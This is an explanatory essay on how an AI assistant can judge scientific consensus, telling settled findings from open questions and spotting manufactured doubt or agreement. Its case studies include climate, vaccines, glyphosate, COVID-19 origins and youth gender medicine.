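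No single explanation dominated. The three mechanisms with the most supporting papers were magnetic fluctuations, vibrations of the crystal lattice, and direct interactions among electrons. Support for each varied by material, which fits what physicists already believed. A breakdown by material is more useful to an AI assistant than one overall percentage, because a user who asks about copper-based superconductors should not get an answer based on papers about other materials.

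Cheng and colleagues also used 50 randomly chosen papers to check how stable the scores were. They reworded the examples and the abstracts, varied the randomness of the output and tried five different models. The ranking of the mechanisms stayed much the same, and switching models made the largest difference. But only about 30% of the full set supported any mechanism, so a typical sample of 50 would contain only about 15 papers that did. All five models came from OpenAI and may well share errors, so their scores could be stable but wrong.

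Their method has the same problems as counting papers, along with others. Choosing the most-cited papers favours established views. Cheng and colleagues note that the system doesn't fully separate authors' findings from their interpretations and can't distinguish supporting citations from critical ones. When they gave more weight to highly cited papers and newer techniques, the apparent support for several mechanisms changed, and there is no obviously correct set of weights.

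Researchers still need to compare the model's scores with physicists' own judgments. They could send the nine mechanisms to a few hundred specialists and ask how plausible each one is for each material. If the specialists' answers matched the model's scores in several fields like this one, a developer would have good reason to use the method where no survey exists. Until then, an assistant can use the method to find the competing views, but shouldn't present the scores as the share of experts who hold each one.

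## Telling settled findings from open questions in the same field

Each measure of expert agreement applies to a specific claim. The 97% figure for climate scientists measures agreement that humans are causing global warming, not agreement about whether Florida will see more hurricanes. An assistant therefore has to work out whether a question is about something the field has settled or something its researchers still dispute.

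### Core and frontier

The sociologist Stephen Cole divides each science into a core and a research frontier in *Making Science* (1992). In *What's Wrong with Sociology?*, he describes the core as a small group of theories, methods and model examples that nearly everyone in the field accepts as true and important, such as quantum mechanics in physics. The frontier is all newly produced knowledge. Other researchers ignore most of it and reject most of the rest, so only a tiny fraction enters the core.

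"The science is settled" is never true of a whole field, because an active field always has open questions, and settling one tends to raise others. In *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, Shwed and Bearman describe climate research as a spiral in which recent answers quickly generate new questions.

Fields differ a great deal in how much settled knowledge, or core, they have. Cole compared introductory textbooks and found that physics texts had about 100 references, mostly to older work, while sociology texts usually had more than 800, mostly to recent work. But at the frontier, where research is still new, he found that reviewers of grant proposals to the US National Science Foundation disagreed with each other about as often in the natural sciences as in the social sciences. A new result in physics therefore doesn't deserve the confidence that people rightly have in quantum mechanics.

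### Warming, evolution and vaccines

Human influence on the climate is a settled finding. WMO's *Regional trends in extreme events in the IPCC 2021 report*, from the UN's weather agency, calls it "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the climate. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubles and stays there, is less certain. In 2021 the IPCC put it at about 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C, and much of the uncertainty comes from how clouds respond. Some researchers have since published estimates outside that range, including about 2.2°C from Nicholas Lewis (2022) and about 4.5°C from James Hansen and colleagues (2025). The difference matters a great deal for policy, but even the lowest of these estimates implies that carbon dioxide warms the planet substantially.

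In biology, common descent is settled. Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes and the other great apes have 24, so if they share an ancestor, two of that ancestor's chromosomes probably fused in the human line. Geneticists found traces of this fusion in human chromosome 2. Biologists still argue about mechanisms, including how much of the change in DNA comes from natural selection and how much from chance. Andrew Kern and Matthew Hahn (2018) argued that genome data had undermined the neutral theory, which gives chance the larger role, and Jeffrey Jensen and colleagues (2019) defended it. Both sides compare the DNA of related species, which makes sense only if those species have a common ancestor.

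Vaccine experts agree that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine does not cause autism, but how many vaccines children need, and when, is more open to discussion. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's Executive Order Means for Childhood Vaccinations*, the United States recommends childhood vaccines against 17 diseases, many European countries against 15 or more, and Denmark against ten. Some of the differences reflect which diseases are common in each country, which is why Japanese children get a vaccine against Japanese encephalitis and American children don't. Others reflect health systems, since a government-run system can more easily find and vaccinate only the people at high risk.

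The recommended timing of vaccines also changes as evidence comes in. In January 2026 the United Kingdom moved the second MMR dose from three years and four months to 18 months. In 2013 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine found no evidence that the American schedule was unsafe, but noted that few studies had examined it as a whole. A parent's question about timing is therefore reasonable, and an assistant shouldn't treat it as a sign of opposition to vaccines.

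### Will climate change make hurricanes worse?

Experts are much surer of some claims in this question than of others. The table uses the IPCC's 2021 assessment, mostly the chapter *Weather and Climate Extreme Events in a Changing Climate* by Seneviratne, Zhang and colleagues. The chapter covers tropical cyclones, a term that includes hurricanes and typhoons.

| Claim | IPCC's conclusion | Confidence |
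|---|---|---|
| Humans have warmed the climate | Yes | Unequivocal |
| Hurricanes will bring heavier rain | Yes | High |
| A larger share of hurricanes will be intense | Yes | High |
| There will be more hurricanes in total | No, the global number will fall or stay the same | Medium |
| The share of major hurricanes has already risen | Yes, over the past four decades | Likely |

The IPCC is sometimes more confident about the future than about the past. In a summary diagram, it has high confidence that storms will bring heavier rain in future, but low confidence that they already do, because reliable records are lacking. The forecast depends less on those records, since warmer air holds about 7% more moisture per degree Celsius. By contrast, the IPCC has medium confidence that storms now cross the United States more slowly, but low confidence that they will slow further, because few studies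 have looked at this. An assistant therefore can't assume that a past trend will continue, or that a predicted change has already been observed.

Projected changes may also vary between oceans, according to the Hong Kong Observatory. In 2019, an IPCC report gave medium confidence to a human contribution to the rise in Atlantic hurricane activity since the 1970s, according to a report carried by WJCT, a Florida public radio station. The 2021 assessment acknowledged this finding but concluded that there was still no consensus.

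An assistant could combine all this as follows.

> Yes, in some important ways, though there may not be more of them. Scientists are confident that hurricanes will bring heavier rain as the world warms, roughly 7% more per degree Celsius, and that a larger share of them will be very strong. Higher seas will also make flooding worse on many coasts. The number of hurricanes worldwide will probably stay the same or fall. Major hurricanes already seem to make up a larger share of the total than they did 40 years ago, and natural variation probably doesn't explain all of that. Atlantic storms have become more active since the 1970s, but experts disagree about how much of that is due to humans.

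The answer doesn't include the phrases "the science is settled" or "scientists disagree", although each would be true of part of it. The user can also act on the answer, since someone who lives near a river can prepare for heavier rain whatever happens to the number of storms.

### Borrowing doubt and borrowing authority

People can mislead others by citing a dispute over an open question as a reason to doubt settled findings. A recent example is President Trump's August 10, 2026 order on childhood vaccines. The order starts from a real difference between national vaccine schedules. The White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) uses the term "consensus vaccines" for vaccines that all peer countries recommend. The Associated Press' *Trump signs order calling for spacing out childhood vaccines* (2026) reports that, at the signing, Trump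 repeatedly suggested that the number or timing of shots could play a role in rising autism rates.

The schedules don't support that. A country may leave out a vaccine because the disease is rare there, so a vaccine can lack this kind of consensus even if every expert thinks it is safe. The order also advises splitting the MMR vaccine into three shots, yet Denmark, with its short schedule, gives the combined one. When Japan separated the shots in the 1990s, outbreaks of all three diseases increased, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If a user cites the Danish schedule as evidence about autism, the assistant should confirm that the schedules differ, explain why, and say that the finding on autism doesn't depend on them.

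The opposite mistake is to present an open question as settled. In his film *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), Al Gore cited Naomi Oreskes's survey of 928 scientific papers, which had found none that rejected the consensus on global warming. He also blamed global warming for Hurricane Katrina, a claim the survey had not covered. In 2007 an English High Court judge, ruling on whether schools could show the film, found good support for its main claims about climate change but too little evidence for the one about Katrina. A viewer who later learned this might reasonably come to doubt the settled findings in the film too.

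Both mistakes are easy to make with real citations. *Selective and Deceptive Citation in the Construction of Dueling Consensuses* (Beers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes how science journalists and conspiracy theorists cited research on masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, turning the scientific evidence into two opposed consensuses. Beers and colleagues want publishers to put large warnings on papers that people often misuse, and scientists to write abstracts that are harder to misquote. Until that happens, an assistant should check whether a paper reaches the conclusion that a user cites it for.

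### Nutrition, a field with a thin core

Nutrition scientists agree that vitamin C prevents scurvy and that industrial trans fats are bad for the heart. They agree much less about how diet affects the risk of chronic disease. Heart disease develops over decades, and few people will keep to an assigned diet for that long, so researchers often rely on what people remember eating.

The two sides of a dispute may also use different evidence. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* traces citations in reviews of whether fat-controlled diets help people who already have heart disease. The disagreement seemed to come more from the choice of studies than from rival theories. Ludovic Trinquart and colleagues (2016) found a similar split in research on salt. Of 269 reports on whether eating less salt would make a whole population healthier, 54% supported the idea, 33% contradicted it and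 13% were inconclusive. Reports on each side mostly cited others that agreed with them.

If experts divide in roughly the same way as these reports, the criterion counts all three views about salt as reasonable, which doesn't help someone decide how much salt to eat. The assistant can give a more useful answer by looking for a narrower claim that experts accept. Hardly any of them dispute that eating less salt lowers blood pressure, especially in people whose blood pressure is high. They disagree mostly about whether healthy people who eat a moderate amount would benefit from eating much less. The assistant should also look for reviews that cite both camps, since a search that starts from one paper may find only papers that agree with it.

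### Signs that a claim has settled

The strongest sign that a finding is settled is that independent lines of evidence agree, as fossils, anatomy and DNA do on common descent. Even this can fail if all the methods omit the same thing. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth from its loss of heat, the Sun's supply of energy and the slowing of the Earth's spin. All three estimates were far below the actual 4.5 billion years. None could account for physics that was still undiscovered, such as the nuclear fusion that powers the Sun.

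Textbooks are easier to check. A claim that has appeared in nearly all of them for 20 years is probably settled. But textbook writers copy from each other, and for about three decades they said humans have 48 chromosomes, until Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan counted 46 in 1956. In a field like sociology, many textbook claims also come from research that isn't yet settled.

Researchers also tend to stop challenging a claim once it is settled. Shwed and Bearman's earlier paper, *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), used citations to detect this without asking experts. Papers on a disputed question form clusters, and as consensus develops, the divisions between clusters matter less to the citation network's overall structure. Shwed and Bearman tested the method on questions that researchers had already settled, including the findings that smoking causes cancer and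 that coffee does not.

A lack of published objections is weak evidence that a finding is settled, because scientists rarely contradict each other openly. *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* reports signs of disagreement in only 0.31% of the sentences that cite another paper, ranging from 0.06% in mathematics and computer science to 0.61% in the social sciences and humanities. A new finding may also go unchallenged because no one has read it.

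Challenges can also continue long after experts have agreed. Shwed and Bearman found that researchers studying autism and vaccines kept responding to irrelevant criticism from outside the field. Critics objected that Shwed and Bearman's method doesn't separate approving citations from disapproving ones. That matters here because Andrew Wakefield's retracted 1998 paper, which started the MMR scare, is cited very often, and *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* (2019) shows that most of the works citing it did so to criticise it.

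Finally, practical use is good evidence that a claim is settled, because a tool that relies on the claim would visibly stop working if the claim were badly wrong. Engineers correct the clocks on GPS satellites for relativity, and without the correction, positions would drift by kilometres a day. Use in further research is much weaker evidence. For two decades, psychiatrists published studies that assumed a link between depression and certain well-known genes. Richard Border and colleagues (2019) then tested 18 of these genes in samples of up to 443,264 people and found that, as a group, they were no more closely linked to depression than other genes.

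A developer can also apply these signs to claims that are only partly settled. The IPCC's range for climate sensitivity, 2.5°C to 4°C, draws on several lines of evidence, including temperature records, ancient climates and the physics of clouds, and other scientists use it to project future warming. But specialists still publish estimates above and below it. An assistant should give the IPCC's range as the leading estimate and mention that some researchers disagree with it. It should state without any such qualification that humans are warming the planet.

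## Checking whether doubt or agreement was manufactured

A company can gain if the public thinks experts are still arguing about the harm its product does, or if experts seem to agree that a product it needs approved is safe. Manufactured doubt is disagreement that an interested party has produced or amplified, and manufactured consensus is apparent agreement that comes from funding, ghostwriting, pressure or organised statements. Either can mislead an assistant that counts papers or experts, because the papers may be real and the experts well qualified.

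### The tobacco companies and Exxon

In 1953 researchers reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed cancer, and newspapers across the United States carried the story. That December the heads of six large tobacco companies agreed on a response with the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018, *How to Beat Science and Influence People*). *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that John Hill, who ran the firm, had convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. In 1954 the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and hired a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little, to run it.

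The committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed favourable studies and questioned the rest. The committee also supported sound research on how asbestos causes lung cancer, because another cause of the disease drew attention away from cigarettes.

The companies' own research had already linked smoking to disease, but the public learned this only decades later, from whistleblowers and lawsuits. In a 1969 memo, an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* notes that a 1998 legal settlement dissolved the committee's successor and two other industry research bodies.

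In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the same tactics through later disputes and found some of the same people involved. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, ran a research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. He also helped found an institute that later disputed climate science, though neither subject was his field.

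Exxon's scientists understood global warming well. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected every available forecast that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003. The forecasts predicted an average of about 0.2°C of warming per decade. Most matched the warming that followed, and they were at least as good as forecasts by academics and governments. Yet in 1997 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. The company denies misleading the public and says its understanding developed along with that of other scientists.

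An even-handed assistant would also ask who paid for the study of Exxon. Supran and colleagues received funding from Harvard and from the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity that has publicly accused Exxon of deception. The study passes this check fairly easily, because anyone can compare Exxon's old forecasts with the temperature record.

### How honest results can mislead

Internal documents usually come out too late to help someone who needs an answer now. Knowing how selective reporting works is more useful, and Weatherall and colleagues built a model of it. In the model, an old treatment succeeds 50% of the time and a new one 55%, but nobody knows yet whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. Scientists test the new treatment and share their results. Policymakers hear from some of the scientists and also from a propagandist, who passes on only the results that make the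 new treatment look worse.

Suppose each study has ten patients. The chance of four or fewer successes is

Σ C(10, i) × 0.55ⁱ × 0.45¹⁰⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to 4, or about 26%

About 26 of every 100 honest studies will point the wrong way. In those 26, the treatment succeeds only about 35% of the time on average. Someone who saw only those studies would think it much worse than the old treatment, even though nobody had faked or hidden a result.

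Most people also hear from other sources, so the outcome depends on which source has more influence. Suppose an observer thinks the new treatment succeeds either 55% or 45% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a study with x successes in ten trials multiplies the odds on 55% by (0.55/0.45)²ˣ⁻¹⁰. Six successes raise the odds by about half, and four cut them by a third. If 20 scientists each run one study per round, the propagandist has about five unfavourable results to pass on each time. To move towards 55%, the true rate, on average, the observer has to hear directly from at least 16 of the 20 scientists. If the observer notices repeated studies and counts each only once, nine are enough.

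Larger studies leave the propagandist with much less to work with:

| Patients per study | Honest studies with successes in under half the patients |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.1% |

A company that runs its own trials and publishes only the ones it likes has the opposite incentive. With money for 1,000 patients, it does best to split them into as many tiny studies as it can get away with, because a single large trial would probably show that the treatment works.

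The policymakers in the model are rather naive, because they treat the propagandist's studies like any others. Someone who knew the propagandist was holding back good results would discount the bad ones. The model also applies to people who mean no harm. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round. The policymakers never did better than they would have with two results picked at random, and often learned much more slowly. An assistant that looks up one study for and one against makes the same mistake. It should look for all the studies, or for a review that pools them, which it can do far more easily than a busy official can.

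A sponsor can also influence which studies exist. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner (2017) call this industrial selection. Scientists already differ in their methods, and some methods favour the sponsor. The sponsor funds the scientists who use those methods. These scientists then publish more and train more students, so their methods spread through the field without anyone changing their mind for money. In Holman and Bruner's example, companies funded studies of whether a class of drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. The drugs did, but later trials that counted deaths found that they were killing patients. A check for fraud or bribery would have found nothing wrong with the earlier studies, so an assistant also needs to ask whether the studies measured what the user cares about.

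### How much sponsorship changes results

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published in 2017, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

| Outcome | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
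| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. That is a real bias, but it would not justify ignoring sponsored trials, because there would be little evidence on many drugs without them. The figure for harms comes from only four papers and is too imprecise to draw any conclusion from.

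The usual quality checks don't detect the bias. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on randomisation and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment). The difference may come from earlier choices, such as comparing a new drug with a weak rival. Some of it could also arise without bias, if companies mostly test drugs that already look promising. Since sponsored studies' conclusions match their results less closely, an assistant should take its claims from the results, not from the last line of the abstract.

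### Sugar and the 1967 review

In 1967 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a review of diet and heart disease by Harvard nutritionists. Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz showed in 2016 that the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body, had commissioned the review and paid the nutritionists $6,500, which the review did not disclose. *In defense of sugar* describes the review as stressing the uncertainty of the evidence against sugar while overstating the certainty of the evidence against saturated fat. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) reports that in the following years the foundation paid for experiments on rats, then ended them without publishing the results after they suggested that sugar might be harmful.

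The sugar industry started earlier than tobacco. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, it set up its foundation in 1943, and the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director in 1954.

It is less clear how much the 1967 review mattered. David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer (2018) replied that such funding was normal at the time and that many researchers without sugar industry funding also blamed saturated fat. This seems a fair objection to the idea that one payment misled nutrition science for decades. It doesn't excuse the hidden payment, and an assistant should not count the review as an independent judgment.

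### The ghostwritten review of glyphosate

Monsanto developed the weedkiller Roundup, whose best-known active ingredient is glyphosate. In 2000, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review that found no risk to human health. It became one of the 0.1% most cited papers on glyphosate. In 2017, a lawsuit revealed an email in which a Monsanto employee suggested saving money on a new paper by having the company write it, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak", as they had in 2000.

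The journal retracted the review only in late 2025, after Oreskes and Alexander Kaurov asked it to, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). The editor, Martin van den Berg, objected that the review appeared to have hidden co-authors and that it relied on Monsanto's unpublished cancer studies when other studies existed. He took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, says the acknowledgments disclosed the company's help.

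More than 60 researchers want the retraction reversed. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (July 2026), call it censorship because the editor did not show that the science was wrong. They add that later panels with access to all the data reached similar conclusions. Borgert argues in Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026) that academics are also biased, since a study that finds harm is easier to publish and fund than one that finds none. He is right that null results are hard to publish, but university researchers don't usually stand to lose a product over their results.

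Both sides have interests to declare. Borgert has worked for Monsanto and Bayer. His co-signatories include Helmut Greim and the current editor of a journal that published two glyphosate papers now under investigation by their publisher. One of those papers is Greim's 2015 review. Jason MacLean, who has asked for both papers to be retracted, has testified as an expert for people suing over glyphosate. According to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026), the authors who replied stand by their work, and one of them, David Kirkland, denies that Monsanto ghostwrote his 2013 paper. But a *Mother Jones* report, summarised in SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026), cites an internal memo to show that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had known about ghostwriting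 in that paper for nearly a decade and kept relying on it.

An assistant should ask how much of the agreement would remain without the suspect papers. Most regulators, including the EPA, have concluded that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer in people. Borgert says European regulators found that ghostwriting would not have changed their evaluation, because 20 years of later studies gave similar results. The EPA says its new assessment will not use the retracted review, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). But the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, since the cancer agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators assess whether it does so at the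 doses people receive.

The evidence was still changing in late 2026. In November, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health released three analyses linking glyphosate to cancer, according to *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group. The institutes belong to the health department under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who once helped represent plaintiffs against Monsanto. Gillam (2026) reports in *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety* that the department is also working with the EPA on a wider review. On December 5, PBS News still described researchers as divided in *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026). An assistant should present both views as reasonable and say that most regulators take the reassuring one.

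*The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (Kaurov and Oreskes, Undark, 2025) reports that government pages and Wikipedia articles repeated the review's findings, mostly without a warning, and that AI developers train models on Wikipedia. A language model can therefore learn the conclusion from hundreds of texts without learning that they share one source.

### Where COVID-19 came from

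On February 19, 2020, the *Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a letter in which 27 scientists condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". They declared no competing interests. Emails released that November showed Peter Daszak had drafted the letter and recruited signatories. His organisation, EcoHealth Alliance, had passed US government money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory under suspicion. He had assured colleagues that nobody could trace the statement to any one organisation. In June 2021 the *Lancet* published a fuller declaration of his interests.

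"The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2", a second influential paper, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2020, called every laboratory scenario implausible. Messages that congressional investigators published in 2023 show that some of its authors had taken a laboratory escape seriously only weeks before. They say they changed their minds as they studied the evidence. That is possible, but readers in 2020 saw much more certainty than these authors had felt in February.

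In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. The rule did not strictly cover the accidental escape of a natural virus, though people often confused the two claims. Eighteen scientists wrote in *Science* on May 14 that natural and laboratory origins both remained viable. On May 26 President Biden ordered a new intelligence review, and Facebook dropped its rule the same day. Researchers had discovered little about the virus in those three months. Facebook had treated an open question as settled, partly because prominent scientists had presented it that way.

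US intelligence agencies have disagreed ever since:

| Date | Body | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Natural | Low |
| August 2021 | FBI | Laboratory | Moderate |
| February 2023 | Department of Energy | Laboratory | Low |
| January 2025 | CIA | Laboratory | Low |

The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory origin as the truth, which goes well beyond what these assessments support. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, released files on the assessments, according to IANS's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments* (2026). She said the files show that Anthony Fauci, formerly the government's leading infectious-disease official, had influenced the assessments. Even if he did, that doesn't establish where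 the virus came from.

Most specialists lean towards a natural origin. In a 2024 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, 168 experts put the probability of a natural origin at 77% on average, and of a research accident at 21%. Their main evidence is that many of the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals. Researchers published the most detailed analyses of that pattern in 2022, after Daszak's letter, so the letter is no reason to dismiss them. But a WHO advisory group said in June 2025 that, although the evidence leaned towards animals, it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not shared the information the group needed.

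An assistant could answer as follows.

> Nobody knows for certain. Most specialists think the virus probably passed to people from animals, because many of the first known cases were near a Wuhan market that sold live wildlife. The CIA and the FBI think a laboratory accident is more likely, though the CIA has low confidence in that conclusion. Most of their evidence is secret. Nobody has found the animal the virus came from, or shown that a laboratory in Wuhan had the virus before the outbreak. China has not released early patient data and laboratory records that might help settle the question.

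### The danger of policing dissent

In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), the philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object to attempts to single out "bad" dissent. They argue that none of the proposed signs they examine, including bad faith and a refusal to answer criticism, reliably separates harmful dissent from useful dissent. Motives are hard to establish, and a critic with a selfish motive may still have found a real error. Scientists who fear being called deniers may also keep legitimate doubts to themselves. De Melo-Martín and Intemann think dissent does damage mostly where the public already distrusts scientists or where people disguise a dispute over values as one about facts, and they would rather deal with those problems directly.

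Facebook's rule is a good example of what they fear. Their argument is weaker against an assistant that gives less weight to a paper because its sponsor chose which results to publish, since this requires no guess about anyone's motives and leaves the paper available. The argument does apply to an assistant that dismisses a critic as a shill. If a toxicologist with industry funding says that a study used too few rats, the assistant should check whether it did.

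### Funding, replication and spread

An answer-writer can begin by finding out who funded and wrote the main studies, and should do this for both sides. This information is usually in the funding statement, the acknowledgments and any later corrections. Funding from an interested party is a reason to look further, and a stronger one if it was hidden. Governments and campaign groups have interests too, as the change to the CDC's page on autism showed, and so do AI companies when the subject is AI risk.

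Independent replication is harder to fake. The assistant should check whether a team with different funding, its own data and preferably a different method has reproduced the finding, and whether the finding holds without the sponsored studies. The link between smoking and lung cancer holds up easily, because researchers found it in many populations and tobacco companies found it themselves. The origin of COVID-19 offers no experiment to repeat, which is one reason to keep both natural spillover and a lab leak in the answer.

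Agreement across countries and funders also helps, since one company or government can rarely control them all. But manufacturers often submit the same studies to regulators around the world, so ten agencies may have reviewed the same evidence. Critics of industry can overlap too. Oreskes helped write the history of the tobacco campaign, the study of Exxon and the request to retract the glyphosate review, so an assistant that cites all three should not count them as independent sources. They are credible mostly because of the company documents, which other people can read.

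## Answering when expert bodies disagree about a treatment

Medical bodies can read the same studies in good faith and still give opposite advice, as they do in youth gender medicine. Some adolescents have gender incongruence, a lasting mismatch between their gender and the sex on their birth record. Many are badly distressed by this mismatch, and doctors call that distress gender dysphoria. Doctors may offer two kinds of drug. Puberty blockers (gonadotropin-releasing hormone analogues) pause puberty while the patient takes them. Hormone treatment uses testosterone or oestrogen to bring on some of the physical changes of the other sex, including a deeper voice or breast growth, which are permanent.

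Both treatments are rare. The Endocrine Society, a body of hormone specialists, told Good Morning America that fewer than one in 1,000 privately insured American adolescents received either one from 2018 to 2022. Doctors have long given blockers to children who start puberty too early. They are less sure what the drugs do to older children with gender incongruence. A British trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *PATHWAYS TRIAL, PATHWAYS HORIZON INTENSIVE, PATHWAYS CONNECT* (2025), warns that blockers slow the strengthening of bones and may affect sexual function, memory and, if the patient goes on to take hormones, fertility.

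### What each body advises

In the table, WPATH is the World Professional Association for Transgender Health, a society of clinicians in the field, and HHS is the US Department of Health and Human Services.

| Date | Body | Advice for under-18s | Review behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Endocrine Society | Blockers once puberty starts, hormones usually from about 16 | Two reviews of hormones' physical effects |
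| 2018 | American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) | Access to both | No systematic review; the academy ordered one in 2023 |
| 2020 | Finland | Psychosocial support first, drugs in selected cases | Systematic review |
| February 2022 | Sweden | Drugs only in research or exceptional cases | Systematic review by a state agency |
| September 2022 | WPATH | Both, after assessment | None on adolescent outcomes, because WPATH thought there were too few studies |
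| April 2024 | Cass Review, England | Blockers only in research, hormones from 16 with extreme caution | Systematic reviews by the University of York |
| March 2025 | Medical societies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland | Both, case by case | Literature search and votes among experts |
| May 2025 | HHS | Psychotherapy preferred | Overview of earlier systematic reviews |
| March 2026 | NHS England | Proposes no routine hormones | New evidence reviews |
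| November 2026 | National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), Australia | Draft: blockers for some | New systematic review |

The HHS report has less official force than its place in the table suggests. As Healthcare Dive noted, it makes no policy recommendations and is not clinical guidance. Expert bodies also disagree within countries. In 2024, a year before the German-language guideline, the German Medical Assembly called for limiting puberty blockers to controlled studies.

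Hilary Cass, the paediatrician who led the English review, called this an area of "remarkably weak evidence", according to New Statesman (2025). The York team found 50 studies of blockers and rated only one as high quality. The British government then banned new private prescriptions, after the Commission on Human Medicines criticised how doctors prescribed the drugs.

### The changes of 2026

The main event in Britain was PATHWAYS, the trial Cass had asked for. It will randomly assign 226 young people to start blockers at once or after a year, and compare the two groups over two years. It will also follow 300 others who don't take blockers. In February the medicines regulator raised concerns, and Streeting (2026), then health secretary, told Parliament that preparations had stopped. The researchers replied that the regulator's questions were not based on new scientific evidence (Clinical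 Trials Arena's *UK MHRA sets path for puberty blocker trial to continue*). In June the regulator accepted a revised plan with minimum ages and clearer rules for stopping treatment, according to MHRA's *Update on the PATHWAYS clinical trial*. The minimum is 11 for participants registered female at birth and 12 for those registered male.

Opponents of the trial, including a former patient, Keira Bell, went to court to stop it. On July 31 a High Court judge refused them permission to proceed, explaining that courts must be very cautious about overruling specialist regulators (Chamberlain, 2026, *Bayswater Support Group v Health Research Authority*). Recruitment has since begun.

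In March, NHS England stopped giving hormones to new patients under 18. It had previously allowed them at 16 and 17, according to BMJ's *NHS halts cross sex hormone treatment for under 18s*. This complicated the trial because teenagers who finish a course of blockers may be unable to move on to hormones. The regulator had to consider that before approving the new plan.

In the United States the conflict has been mostly legal and political. In February the American Society of Plastic Surgeons advised surgeons to wait until patients are 19, and HHS (2026) praised it. In May a federal judge blocked a Federal Trade Commission investigation of WPATH and the Endocrine Society, finding that it rested partly on "hostility toward WPATH's viewpoint" (The Washington Times, 2026). The next month the FTC and four states sued WPATH, alleging that it had misled parents about the medical consensus. WPATH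 (2026) called this an abuse of authority. States that permit the treatment backed WPATH in a brief, arguing that regulating medicine is their job (Commonwealth of Massachusetts, 2026). In August, Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, said it would stop paying for hormones and surgery for minors (ABC News' *Medicaid will stop paying for some gender-affirming care for transgender minors*, 2026). In October HHS wrote to the main medical societies to demand a clear statement of their positions (Walker's *HHS Demands Answers From Medical Orgs Over Support for Youth Gender-Affirming Care*, 2026).

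By contrast, Australia's NHMRC published draft advice on November 16 that supports puberty blockers for some adolescents. It is open for comment until January 18, 2027. The Australian GPs' college reported the advice under the headline *Landmark review backs puberty blockers for Australian youth* (Wisbey, 2026), while The Queenslander used *Stricter scrutiny urged for puberty blocker treatments* (2026). Both headlines are fair, because the committee wants doctors to be able to prescribe the drugs and also wants careful assessment and monitoring. An assistant that relied on search results could report only the support or only the call for scrutiny as if it were the full advice.

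### What the bodies disagree about

The expert bodies disagree little about the quality of the studies. Cass, HHS, NHS England and the NHMRC all consider the evidence weak, though WPATH and the AAP usually describe it more favourably. NHS England's reviewers looked for studies of ten combinations of patient and drug. They found none for eight and weak evidence of benefit for the other two, according to NHS England's *Clinical policy* (2026).

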